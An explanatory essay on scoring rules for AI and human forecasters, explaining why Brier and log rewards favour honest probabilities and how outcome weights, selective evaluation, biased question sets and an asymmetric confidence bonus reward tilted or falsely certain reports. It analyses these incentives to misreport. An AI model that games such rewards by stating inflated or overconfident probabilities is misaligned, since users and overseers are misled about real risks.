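# Can rewards that emphasize high-stakes outcomes keep AI forecasters honest?

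## How scoring rules reward honest probabilities

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Weather services and economic forecasters have published these forecasts for decades. More recently, companies and universities have begun training large language models to make them, with rewards based on what turns out to be true. The best AI forecasters, whether or not they were trained this way, now perform close to the level of skilled humans. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professionals at the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, similarly found that the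 two are probably at parity.

A designer may want rare disasters to count for more in the reward because they matter far more than most events. Ordinary scoring rules give the model no reason to state anything other than its best estimate, but the extra weight might.

### Scoring a single forecast

A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Suppose a model gives a dam a 5% chance of failing this year. If the dam holds, that is compatible with 5%, but also with 0.1% and 30%. If it fails, 5% could still have been right, because a 5% chance means that about one in twenty dams in that condition would fail. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a forecast of 0.7, which is calibrated only in aggregate, and about 30% of such events should not happen.

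A scoring rule avoids this problem by grading the reported probability instead of declaring it right or wrong. It is a formula that computes a reward from that probability and the actual outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard reference on the subject, treats scores as rewards that a forecaster wants to maximize. Many other papers, including several cited below, treat them as losses to be minimized. Flipping the sign converts one into the other. All scores here are rewards, so higher is always better.

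Write p for the reported probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Two rules dominate the field:

- Brier reward: −(p − y)²
- Logarithmic reward: ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

The Brier reward ranges from −1 to 0. A forecaster with no skill who answers 50% to every question receives −0.25 each time, a useful benchmark that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) also gives. The logarithmic reward has no lower bound, and a forecaster who reports 0% for an event that then happens receives minus infinity.

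For the dam, taking 5% as the model's best estimate, the rewards look like this:

| Report | Brier, dam fails | Brier, dam holds | Brier, expected | Log, dam fails | Log, dam holds | Log, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 0 | −0.0500 | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |
| 5% | −0.9025 | −0.0025 | −0.0475 | −2.996 | −0.051 | −0.199 |
| 10% | −0.81 | −0.01 | −0.0500 | −2.303 | −0.105 | −0.215 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.2500 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

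A forecast of 50% would earn more than 5% if the dam fails, and 0% would earn the most if it holds. But the forecaster has to choose before knowing whether the dam will fail, and 5% earns the most on average under both rules.

(A warning about comparing numbers across papers: Gneiting and Raftery sum the squared errors over every possible outcome. On a yes/no question this doubles the figure, since an error on "yes" brings an equal error on "no", and the constant 50% forecast then earns −0.5.)

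### Why the honest report earns the most

The table is no accident of the number 5%. Let q be the forecaster's best estimate. With probability q the event happens and the Brier reward is −(1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not, and the reward is −p². The expected reward for reporting p is therefore

E(p) = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p².

Differentiate with respect to p:

E′(p) = 2q(1 − p) − 2(1 − q)p = 2(q − p).

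The slope of the expected reward is positive when p is below q, zero at p = q and negative when p is above q, so the expected reward has a single peak, at the honest report. Subtracting E(p) from E(q) shows that a forecaster who reports p instead of q loses (p − q)² in expected reward. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) lists this loss among the basic properties of the Brier score. The same argument works for the logarithmic rule, whose expected reward has slope q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is also zero only at p = q.

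A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting the best estimate honestly maximizes expected reward, whatever that estimate is. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected reward. The Brier and logarithmic rules are strictly proper.

Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Under the linear rule, the reward is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. For the dam, an honest 5% has an expected reward of 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, while a report of 0% has 0.95. The best policy is therefore to round every estimate to 0% or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery use the version of this rule for continuous quantities to show that a rule's intuitive appeal doesn't make it proper. Other rules are proper but not strictly proper, such as one that gives one point if the outcome the forecaster rated more likely happens and nothing otherwise. Lying can't raise the expected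 reward under this rule, but reports of 5% and 45% earn the same, so the forecaster has no reason to be precise.

A forecast is "honest" in a narrow sense here if it equals the best estimate the forecaster could make from its information. The term implies nothing about intention, and a poorly informed forecaster can be honest and still far off. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a language-model agent that searches the news before it forecasts, separates poor information from unfaithful reporting. Its "information gap" lies between the best forecast that everything published by the forecast date would support and the best forecast from the articles the agent found. Its "reporting gap" lies between what those articles support and the number the agent states. The paper proves that under a strictly proper score the agent's total expected shortfall is the sum of these gaps,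 so the agent can gain both by searching better and by reporting more faithfully.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

People often judge forecasters by calibration instead. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Forecasts are grouped into bins by stated probability, and each bin's gap is the absolute difference between its average stated probability and the share of its events that happened. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. If 20 of 100 events forecast at 10% happen, and 60 of 100 forecast at 60% happen, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05. Lower is better, since ECE is an error and not a reward.

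Computing ECE requires a batch of forecasts, and the result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. More seriously, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while knowing almost nothing. For example, if five of 100 dams will fail, a forecaster who reports 5% for every dam has an ECE of zero. So does one who inspects the dams and reports 50% for ten with visible cracks, five of which fail, and 0% for the other ninety, which all hold. Only the second forecaster's reports help decide which valley to evacuate.

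The inspector's forecast earns a higher average Brier reward than the constant forecast, −0.025 per dam compared with −0.0475. In a standard decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, the average Brier reward equals resolution (how far the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones), minus miscalibration, minus a term for how unpredictable the events were. The last term is 0.0475 for both forecasters and miscalibration is zero for both, so the difference comes from resolution, which is zero for the constant forecast and 0.0225 for the inspector's. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as sharpness subject to calibration, where sharp forecasts avoid middling probabilities. They note that forecasts from historical averages are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness.

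Knowing the base rate can also earn a large share of the score in tests of AI forecasters. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), from the startup Mantic, scored forecasts on a rescaled logarithmic rule where a constant 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Mantic's trained model earned 45.8. A forecaster could earn 22.3, nearly half as much, without reading the questions, by answering 18.8% to every one, the rate at which comparable questions had come out "yes" in an earlier tournament.

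Forecasters can rank differently on Brier reward and ECE. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 1,265 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, computing ECE over ten bins of equal size. OpenAI's o1 had a better average Brier reward than a much smaller open model that had not yet been trained to forecast (−0.202 against −0.215), but a slightly worse ECE (0.093 against 0.089).

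### Training a language model to state probabilities

A strictly proper score can be used to train a model as well as to grade its forecasts. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a formula assigns each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make better-rewarded responses more likely. This can work without anyone knowing the true probabilities. Each outcome is a noisy signal, but on average over thousands of questions, a strictly proper score favors honest reports. That is a property of the reward itself, and GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, may or may not preserve it.

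Turtel and colleagues used a typical method for one setting, forecasting events outside the model's control. They collected 10,000 Polymarket questions that had already resolved, picked a random date while each question was open, and gave a 14-billion-parameter model the question and news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned in text and stated a probability, and its reward was −(p − y)². A response with no readable probability earned −1, the lowest possible reward. After the model was trained on 100,000 more questions, all synthetic, the average of its seven forecasts per question reached a Brier reward of −0.190 and an ECE of 0.062, both better than o1's. Polymarket's own prices were clearly better, at −0.151 and 0.043.

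Later systems vary the ingredients:

- Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?", and raised its score from 38.6 to the 45.8 mentioned above. Training ran more steadily on the Brier reward than on the logarithmic one, possibly, Mantic suggests, because the Brier reward is bounded.
- *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version, in which agents search for evidence on open questions and receive their Brier reward once the real event resolves.
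- Ye and colleagues had their agent forecast each event on several dates and scored every forecast. Its Brier reward rose from −0.731 to −0.626 on one benchmark. These figures use the summed form and cover questions with more than two answers, so they do not compare with Turtel's.

Ye and colleagues also tested where their gain came from by giving fixed sets of articles to different models. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. The same model scored only 0.011 to 0.016 better with articles the trained agent had found than with articles the untrained agent had found. Most of the improvement on this test therefore came from turning evidence into a probability, although part of it appeared even when the models saw no articles.

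The other setting is verbalized confidence, in which a model states the probability that its own answer is correct. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical format, in which the model answers a question and then adds a line such as "Confidence: 80%". The scoring formulas are the same, with y equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Proper scoring rules are needed because models are usually trained to reason with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A wild guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Wrong answers also get the same reward whether the model is confident or hesitant. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) links this incentive to high rates of hallucination, meaning fluent but false answers. *Reaching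 Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a remedy called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which adds a proper score for the stated confidence to the reward for correctness. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination, with a Brier term, and also uses the confidence the model expresses while it reasons.

Li and colleagues fine-tune the model directly on a Brier loss over the possible confidence values, without reinforcement learning. Across five question sets, this cut a small Llama model's average expected calibration error from 0.277 to 0.108.

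Some projects mix the two settings. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 questions generated from news. Most were free-form, so the model had to name an answer and state its confidence in it, and the reward combined correctness with a Brier term. For the yes/no questions, the reward was the Brier score alone. The distinction matters because a model that picks its own answer has some control over whether y is 1 or 0, whereas a forecaster cannot make the dam fail.

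### Where the stakes could enter

Now suppose that a dam failure with no warning does 10 units of harm, and evacuating the valley when the dam holds does 1 unit. Let q be the chance of failure. Leaving aside the harm from a justified evacuation, the authorities should give a warning when 10q exceeds 1 − q, which happens when q is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. At 5% they should hold off, though that is not far below the threshold.

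The plain Brier reward doesn't account for the stakes of a forecast. A model that believes a dam has a 5% chance of failing but reports 1% loses 0.0016 in expected reward, the same as if it reported 46% for a fair coin toss. The logarithmic rule penalizes errors near zero more heavily, so the dam error loses about thirteen times as much expected reward as the coin error. But the penalty would be the same if the dam stood above an empty desert. Neither formula includes the consequences of an error, so a designer who wants them to count has to add them.

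Extra weight for high stakes can be applied to the question, the probability threshold or the outcome. Weighting the question means that every reward for the dam forecast counts tenfold, whether the dam holds or fails, with the multiplier fixed in advance. Weighting the threshold means that errors around 9%, where the right decision changes, count for more than errors around 60%. Weighting the outcome means multiplying the reward by ten if the dam fails and leaving it unchanged if it holds. This last option follows the costs most literally, but a forecaster who believes the chance of failure is 5% can then expect a higher reward for reporting a different number.

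## The case for weighting rewards by outcome, and how it distorts reports

### Why a designer would want the weights

Skill at forecasting rare events has little effect on the average Brier reward. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give an example with 100 questions, half about events as uncertain as a coin toss and half about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% to every coin-toss question. Another answers 5% to every rare-event question but has modest skill on the coin-toss questions, which raises its average reward on them from −0.25 to −0.15. The first earns −0.125 on average overall and the second about −0.099. The second therefore ranks higher, even though it would give a coming disaster only a 5% chance.

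Outcome weights reverse this. If the designer multiplies the reward by ten whenever a rare event happens, the first forecaster still averages −0.125, because its penalty is zero when the event happens, while the second drops to about −0.30. The same arithmetic applies in training. Xu and colleagues warn that rewards based only on outcomes are sparse and noisy and may, in some set-ups, encourage a model to fall back on base rates. Under the plain Brier reward, a model that answers 5% for every dam scores only 0.0225 lower per dam than one that inspects them for cracks. With a tenfold weight on failures, the gap grows to about 0.32.

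A missed dam failure is worse than a needless evacuation, so it seems odd to train a forecaster as if the two errors were equally bad. *Weighted scoring rules*, a documentation page for the forecast-grading software package scoringrules, cites Leonard Savage's 1971 remark that a scoring rule should make the respondent "work hardest at what the questioner most wants to know".

A distorted report can still lead to a good decision. Under weights of 10 and 1, the report that earns the most passes 50% exactly when the true chance of failure passes 1 in 11, which is where the authorities should start to warn. An official who simply evacuates whenever the reported chance of failure is above 50% then makes the right call at every level of risk, without needing to know how much worse a missed failure is than a needless evacuation.

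Economists built an early statistical version of the idea. Amisano and Giacomini (2005), in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, which appeared in a journal in 2007, wanted to compare density forecasts, meaning forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for a quantity such as next quarter's inflation. They took the logarithmic reward and multiplied it by a weight that depends on the value that occurred:

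w(y) ln f(y),

where f(y) is the density that the forecast gave to the realized value y. The user chooses the weights, so a central bank worried about high inflation can make those quarters count for more. Amisano and Giacomini averaged the weighted rewards of two competing forecasts and tested whether the difference was larger than chance would produce. They used the test to compare models of US inflation.

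Within a few years other statisticians found the flaw. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008) pointed out in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* that scores of this kind favour whichever forecast puts more probability in the chosen region, which biases the test. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) wrote in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* that a forecaster can hedge the weighted test by reporting something other than its best estimate to get a better score.

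### The best report under outcome weights

Gneiting and Ranjan worked out exactly what a forecaster should report instead. For a yes/no question the proof takes three lines. Let q be the forecaster's best estimate, let w₁ be the weight if the event happens and w₀ the weight if it does not, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the rewards that some strictly proper score gives to a report of p in the two cases. The expected weighted reward is

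q w₁ S(p, 1) + (1 − q) w₀ S(p, 0).

Write W = q w₁ + (1 − q) w₀ for the average weight, and t = q w₁ / W. The expression becomes

W × [ t S(p, 1) + (1 − t) S(p, 0) ].

The bracket is the expected unweighted reward of a forecaster whose best estimate is t. Because S is strictly proper, only the report p = t maximizes it. The factor W does not depend on the report, so it does not change which report is best. Outcome weights therefore reward a model that believes q for reporting t.

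With q = 5% and weights of 10 and 1, t = 0.5 / 1.45, or 34.5%. Under the weighted Brier reward, the honest report of 5% earns −0.454 on average, and the tilted report of 34.5% earns −0.328. The logarithmic rule gives different rewards but the same best report, because the proof relies only on S being strictly proper.

The rule is easier to remember in odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and a weight ratio of 10 turns that into 10 to 19. The same multiplication applies at every probability:

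| Best estimate | Ratio 2 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 | Only disasters count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.2% | 50.3% | 100% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 34.5% | 84.0% | 100% |
| 9.1% (1 in 11) | 16.7% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 100% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 71.4% | 96.2% | 100% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 100% |

For a quantity with many possible values, the density forecast with the highest expected reward is proportional to w(y) g(y), where w(y) is the weight on outcome y and g is the forecaster's true density. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes this as an explicit hedging strategy, in which the forecaster multiplies g by the weights and rescales the result so that it totals one.

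The distortion comes from multiplying the reward by a factor that depends on the outcome, not from changing the reward in itself. Ye and colleagues, for example, add terms to their Brier reward for well-formed answers and valid tool calls, and prove that under their assumptions these terms leave the best forecast unchanged. A model can earn them in full whatever probability it states.

### Scoring only the disasters

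In the last column of the table, the weight on uneventful outcomes is zero. A forecaster then does best to report a 100% chance of failure, whether they believe the chance is 1% or 50%, because they aren't penalized for a false alarm if the dam holds. People apply this rule whenever they judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, since leaving out uneventful cases ranks forecasters exactly as giving those cases a weight of zero would.

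Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If forecasters are evaluated only after a calamity has happened, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", and skilful forecasters look incompetent. Their examples of such evaluation include the headlines "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so", both about people who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. The most serious case followed the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, by then reduced to two years.

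To isolate the effect, Lerch and colleagues simulated a quantity made of two parts, a signal that a good forecaster can observe and noise that nobody can. The quantity has a variance of 1, of which the noise supplies two-thirds. Three forecasters compete:

- The perfect forecaster sees the signal and states the correct distribution around it.
- The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run distribution and issues it every time.
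- The extremist sees the signal, then deliberately adds 2.5 to it, which is two and a half times the quantity's standard deviation.

The researchers drew 10,000 cases and scored the forecasters first on all of them and then only on those above 1.64, the top 5%. With signs flipped so that higher is better, the average rewards were:

| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Log reward, all cases | Squared error, top 5% | Log reward, top 5% |
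|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −0.67 | −1.22 | −2.12 | −2.30 |
| Unconditional | −0.99 | −1.42 | −4.30 | −3.03 |
| Extremist | −6.96 | −5.90 | −1.61 | −1.88 |

The extremist scores worst by a wide margin on the full set and best on the extremes. Adding 2.5 every time is still a crude hedge. By the formula above, the best density for the restricted contest is the true density with the part below 1.64 removed and the rest rescaled, which would score even better.

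When Lerch and colleagues made the signal strong relative to the noise, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extreme cases as well. With little noise, an extreme value occurs only when the signal is itself extreme, so the perfect forecaster's prediction is already close and the extremist's is too high. The dilemma therefore arises for events that are hard to predict, such as recessions and earthquakes, which are also the events a designer is most tempted to weight.

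The same paper tests four statistical models on real quarterly data for US growth and inflation from early 1985 to mid-2011. Two were simple models with fixed parameters, one using only a variable's own past and one using four economic series together. The other two were versions of these whose parameters and volatility could drift over time. Over all 106 quarters, the drifting single-variable model forecast both growth and inflation best, at one and four quarters ahead. It ranked first under both the logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities by adding up squared errors at every threshold.

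Lerch and colleagues then kept only quarters with growth below 0.1 or inflation above 0.98, about a tenth of the data in each case. For growth, the fixed single-variable model came first on all four measures. The former winner came last on one, the logarithmic score four quarters ahead, and for inflation it fell to third on every measure. According to the paper's text, the fixed single-variable model won for inflation too, but in its table the fixed four-series model leads on three of the four measures. Oddly, every model also appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter.

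A tenth of 106 quarters is only ten or eleven observations, so chance could have produced some of this reshuffling. The simulation is stronger evidence because it has many cases and the right answer is known. The paper also cites a 2010 study by Denrell and Fang, which found that in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters, those who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

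Selecting cases to score by forecast instead of outcome allows other kinds of gaming. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems, A and B, on heavy rain only, using squared error. If the agency scores only the hours when at least 20 mm fell, B should always forecast the average rainfall it expects in such hours. If the agency scores the hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm, B can forecast exactly 20 to get an hour scored whenever it expects that number to beat A's. Letting A's forecasts alone decide which hours count removes B's incentive to cheat, but A's developers can then avoid the comparison by keeping every forecast just below 20 mm.

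### Weights that enter through the choice of questions

A designer can also weight outcomes through the choice of training cases, without changing the reward. Suppose 1,000 dams each have a 5% chance of failing, and 50 of them fail. To give the model a larger share of failures to learn from, the designer keeps all 50 and a random 95 of the dams that held. Failures now make up 50 of 145 cases, or 34.5%. A model trained on this set with the plain Brier reward gets the highest average reward by reporting 34.5% for a dam whose true risk is 5%. Training on all 1,000 dams with a weight of 10 on failures and 1 on the rest would produce the same distortion.

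If the designer keeps a share s₁ of the questions that resolved "yes" and a share s₀ of those that resolved "no", the chance of "yes" among the kept questions is q s₁ / (q s₁ + (1 − q) s₀). This is exactly the tilted-report formula, with sampling rates in place of weights. Choosing more dam questions because dams matter, before anyone knows which dams will fail, does not have this effect, because it raises both rates by the same factor.

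Machine-learning researchers have long used the equivalence on purpose. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) proved what share of a training set should be negative examples for an ordinary yes/no classifier to make the right decisions when errors have unequal costs. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* describes weighting the examples as the alternative when an algorithm allows it. The tilt is intended when a classifier outputs only a decision, but it is an error when a forecaster outputs a number that people read as a probability.

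Outcome weighting can also enter a training set unnoticed. Many builders of training sets generate questions from news articles after the fact, and Paleka and colleagues note that news is biased towards things that happened. If articles covered every dam failure but only one in a hundred uneventful dam-years, questions drawn from them would weight failures 100 times as heavily as non-failures, and the best answer for a dam with a 5% chance of failing would be 84%. In an existing dataset, they found a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which only someone who had read the story would think to ask. They estimate that over 90% of that dataset is similarly specific, though they admit that the judgment is subjective.

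Some builders add altered versions of each question that resolve the other way. Paleka and colleagues consider this a partial fix. It stops a model from answering "yes" to everything, but the share of "yes" answers then depends on how many altered questions the builder wrote and may not match how often such events happen.

Selection can also have the opposite effect, giving bad outcomes less weight. After a company shuts down, journalists write less about it, so questions about its later revenue (zero) rarely enter the dataset.

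A filter on resolution dates can even give one outcome zero weight. A dataset that keeps only questions resolved by January 2024 might include "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could resolve so early only if the answer was "yes", since a "no" has to wait until 2036. The filter removes every "no" among such questions, so the best report is 100% whatever the evidence. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way.

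### An asymmetric bonus for confidence

*SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to check whether a source document supports a claim. The model labels the claim "Attributable" or "Not Attributable", gives its evidence and reasoning, and states a confidence between 0 and 1. Most of the reward comes from formatting, evidence, reasoning, the label and a diagnosis of what is wrong with the claim. The model also gains 0.15 times its confidence if the label is right and loses 0.10 times its confidence if the label is wrong.

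Let c be the model's actual chance of being right and g the confidence it states. The expected value of the confidence term is

0.15 c g − 0.10 (1 − c) g = (0.25 c − 0.10) g.

This is a straight line in g. It slopes upward when c is above 40%, so the best confidence to report is 1, and downward when c is below 40%, so the best is 0. A model that is 70% sure earns 0.0525 for reporting 70% and 0.075 for reporting 100%.

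The term is linear in the stated confidence, so it pushes reports to an extreme, as the linear rule did for the dam. The unequal amounts also act as outcome weights, moving the point where the best report switches from one extreme to the other from 50% to 40%. A model that picks the likelier of the two labels is always at least 50% sure, so this term gives it the highest expected reward for claiming complete certainty.

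Yuan and colleagues justify the asymmetry by arguing that in safety-critical work an overconfident error does more harm than an overconfident correct answer does good. That argument supports a penalty larger than the bonus, but their penalty is smaller. If the two numbers were swapped, the model would switch from reporting 0 to reporting 1 at 60%, but the reward would still give it no reason to report anything in between.

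The paper does report a bias after training, but it is in the labels. On a benchmark of 1,590 claims, the share of supported claims that the model wrongly flagged as "Not Attributable" rose from 31.8% to 35.9%, while the share of unsupported claims it let through fell from 38.5% to 25.4%. One appendix attributes the bias to the confidence term. The main text and another appendix attribute it to the diagnosis reward, and the published formulas support this second explanation. The confidence term is the same for both labels, but the diagnosis reward favors flagging. Flagging an unsupported claim with a full diagnosis earns 1 and wrongly flagging a supported claim earns 0.3, while passing a supported claim earns 1 and passing an unsupported one earns 0. On that component alone, flagging has the higher expected reward once the chance that the claim is unsupported exceeds about 41%. Including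 the label and confidence terms, at full confidence, raises that threshold to about 48%. An uneven reward therefore probably did bias this model, but it wasn't the uneven reward that the designers chose deliberately.

Two of the trained model's printed outputs report confidences of 0.85 and 0.92. Two examples prove little, but they are consistent with a model that had not yet learned to report a confidence of 1, which would maximize the reward. The confidence term contributes at most 0.15 of a possible 1.28, so it may have pushed the model only weakly towards certainty over about 350 training steps.

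### Dividing the weights out afterwards

A defender of outcome weights has a good reply to all this. The tilt is a known formula, so anyone who knows the weights can undo it. If the model reports r, the honest estimate is

q = r w₀ / (r w₀ + (1 − r) w₁).

For r = 34.5% and weights of 10 and 1, this gives 0.345 / (0.345 + 6.55), or 5%. As long as both weights are positive, a higher estimate always gives a higher report, so the weighting loses no information. The designer could emphasize disasters in training as much as they want and still convert the model's reports into honest probabilities for users.

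The algebra is right, but it assumes a lot about the model and the reader. Dividing by the weights can't recover the original probability if the no-disaster outcome has zero weight, because every forecaster who thinks disaster is possible then reports 100%, whether they put a dam's chance of failing at 1% or 50%. If a continuous quantity is scored only above a threshold, division recovers the relative chances of values above the threshold but not the chance of crossing it, which is usually what people most want to know.

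Clipping causes a milder version of the same loss. Suppose a system caps its reports at 95%. With a weight ratio of 10, it reports 95% for every true probability above 65.5%, and the correction turns all of those reports into 65.5%. With a ratio of 100, it reports 95% for every true probability above 16%. Rounding to whole percentages causes a similar loss near the top of the scale. A model may also learn to clip on its own. Paleka and colleagues show that when a constant share of questions is resolved incorrectly, moving extreme estimates away from 0% and 100% can earn a better logarithmic score than reporting the true probability.

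Incomplete training is the most dangerous case, because the corrected probability of a disaster is then lower than the model's actual estimate. The formula assumes that training has moved the model all the way to the tilted report. If training has moved the report only from 5% to 20%, dividing out the weights gives 2.4%. If the weights had no effect and the model still reports its honest estimate of 5%, the correction gives 0.5%, and a dam that needed watching drops off the list. Learners differ in how much they respond to weighting. Elkan argued that changing the balance of examples has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. Language models are a different kind of learner, but how far one has moved should be measured rather than assumed, especially since GRPO can add hidden weights.

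A designer could check the corrected reports against fresh questions, sampled without regard to how they came out. Among dams with a 5% risk of failure, a thousand cases would include about 50 failures. For an event with a risk of 1 in 10,000, even 100,000 cases would include only about ten. The check is therefore weakest for the rare disasters that motivated the weights.

A reader who receives 34.5% without the weights will take it for a probability. If that reader also knows the harms of evacuating and waiting, and sensibly warns whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 11, those harms count twice, once in the report and once in the threshold. Warnings will then go out whenever the true chance exceeds about 1%, where evacuating does about 0.99 units of expected harm and waiting does 0.10. The weighted number suits only an official who acts when it exceeds 50% and for whom the harms match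 the weights. A farmer downstream deciding whether to move cattle faces different harms and needs the honest 5%. And if the weights came from journalists' habits, nobody knows them well enough to recover the probability from the report.

The defence based on the official who acts at 50% is also weaker than it looked, because that official could make the same decisions from honest reports by acting at 9.1% instead. The remaining argument for emphasis is that a model might get better at predicting disasters if they counted for more in training. That benefit does not require a tilted report. A designer who knows the weights in advance can have the model state its honest estimate and build the tilt into the scoring formula, which is the idea behind properized scores.

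## Emphasizing probability thresholds and properized scores

An official deciding whether to evacuate the valley needs to know only whether the chance of failure is above or below 9.1%, where the expected harms of evacuating and waiting are equal. A farmer deciding whether to move cattle has a different threshold, and so does an insurer deciding how much money to set aside. A designer can reward a forecaster for how well its forecast would serve each of these people, and can give some of them more weight than others, without giving the forecaster a reason to misreport.

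### A proper score as a mixture of decisions

Suppose a person acts if the reported probability p is above a threshold c. We rescale the two harms to add up to 1 and set c to the harm of acting needlessly, so the harm of failing to act before a disaster is 1 − c. For the dam, harms of 1 and 10 become 1/11 and 10/11, so c is 1/11. If the forecaster's best estimate is q, the expected harm is c(1 − q) from acting and (1 − c)q from waiting. The expected harm from waiting is q − c greater than from acting, so the person should act exactly when q is above c.

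Now suppose the forecaster's reward is minus this person's cost. If the forecaster believes q but reports p, the decision changes only when the threshold c lies between p and q. The new decision is then worse by |q − c| on average, so a false report never helps, whatever the threshold. For example, a forecaster might believe 5% but report 1%. The official with a threshold of 9.1% waits in either case. Someone with a threshold of 3% should act but waits instead, which raises their expected cost by 0.02.

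The same is true of any sum over thresholds. Give each threshold a weight v(c) that is zero or positive, and add up the costs. If the event happens, the people who failed to act are those with thresholds above p. If it does not, the people who acted needlessly are those with thresholds below p. The reward is therefore

S(p, 1) = −∫ (1 − c) v(c) dc, taken from p to 1,

S(p, 0) = −∫ c v(c) dc, taken from 0 to p.

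The slope of the expected reward is (q − p) v(p). It is never negative when p is below q and never positive when p is above q, so every choice of threshold weights gives a proper score. The score is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. If an interval has none, the forecaster can move its report within that interval without changing its expected reward.

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen give a short proof along these lines in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (2005). *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Shuford and co-authors. Mark Schervish proved a very general version in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). He also proved the converse, that essentially every proper score for a yes/no event is a mixture of this kind, apart from a term that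 depends only on the outcome. Philosophers use the result too, because they need measures of how accurate a belief is, and *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) works through Schervish's proof for them. On the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein's practical reading, a person who doesn't know which decisions they will face can value a belief by averaging over the good and bad decisions it might lead to, and this average is a proper score.

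A designer who uses the plain Brier reward has already made a choice about stakes. Its threshold weight is 2 everywhere, which gives equal importance to someone who acts at 1% and someone who acts at 60%. The logarithmic rule has v(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit towards 0% and 100%. Under the Brier reward, a forecaster therefore loses as much expected reward by reporting 1% for a dam with a 5% chance of failing as by reporting 46% for a fair coin. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss for the dam is about thirteen times the loss for the coin.

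The mixture can also be used to estimate a classifier's scores without seeing its probabilities. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) estimates the Brier and logarithmic scores by asking only whether each probability is above a randomly drawn threshold. Drawing thresholds uniformly between 0 and 1 works for the Brier score, but it gives very noisy estimates of the logarithmic score if the classifier makes confident mistakes, because so much of that score's weight is near 0 and 1. The paper gets stable estimates by drawing thresholds there more often.

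### Choosing where the weight goes

Buja and colleagues proposed a convenient family of weights with two parameters:

v(c) ∝ c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1).

For positive α and β, this is the shape of the beta distribution, hence the name "beta family". Setting both parameters to 1 gives the Brier reward up to scale, and setting both to 0 gives the logarithmic reward. When both are large and equal, nearly all the weight is close to 50% and the score approaches a count of right and wrong guesses. Unequal parameters shift the emphasis to one side of 50%.

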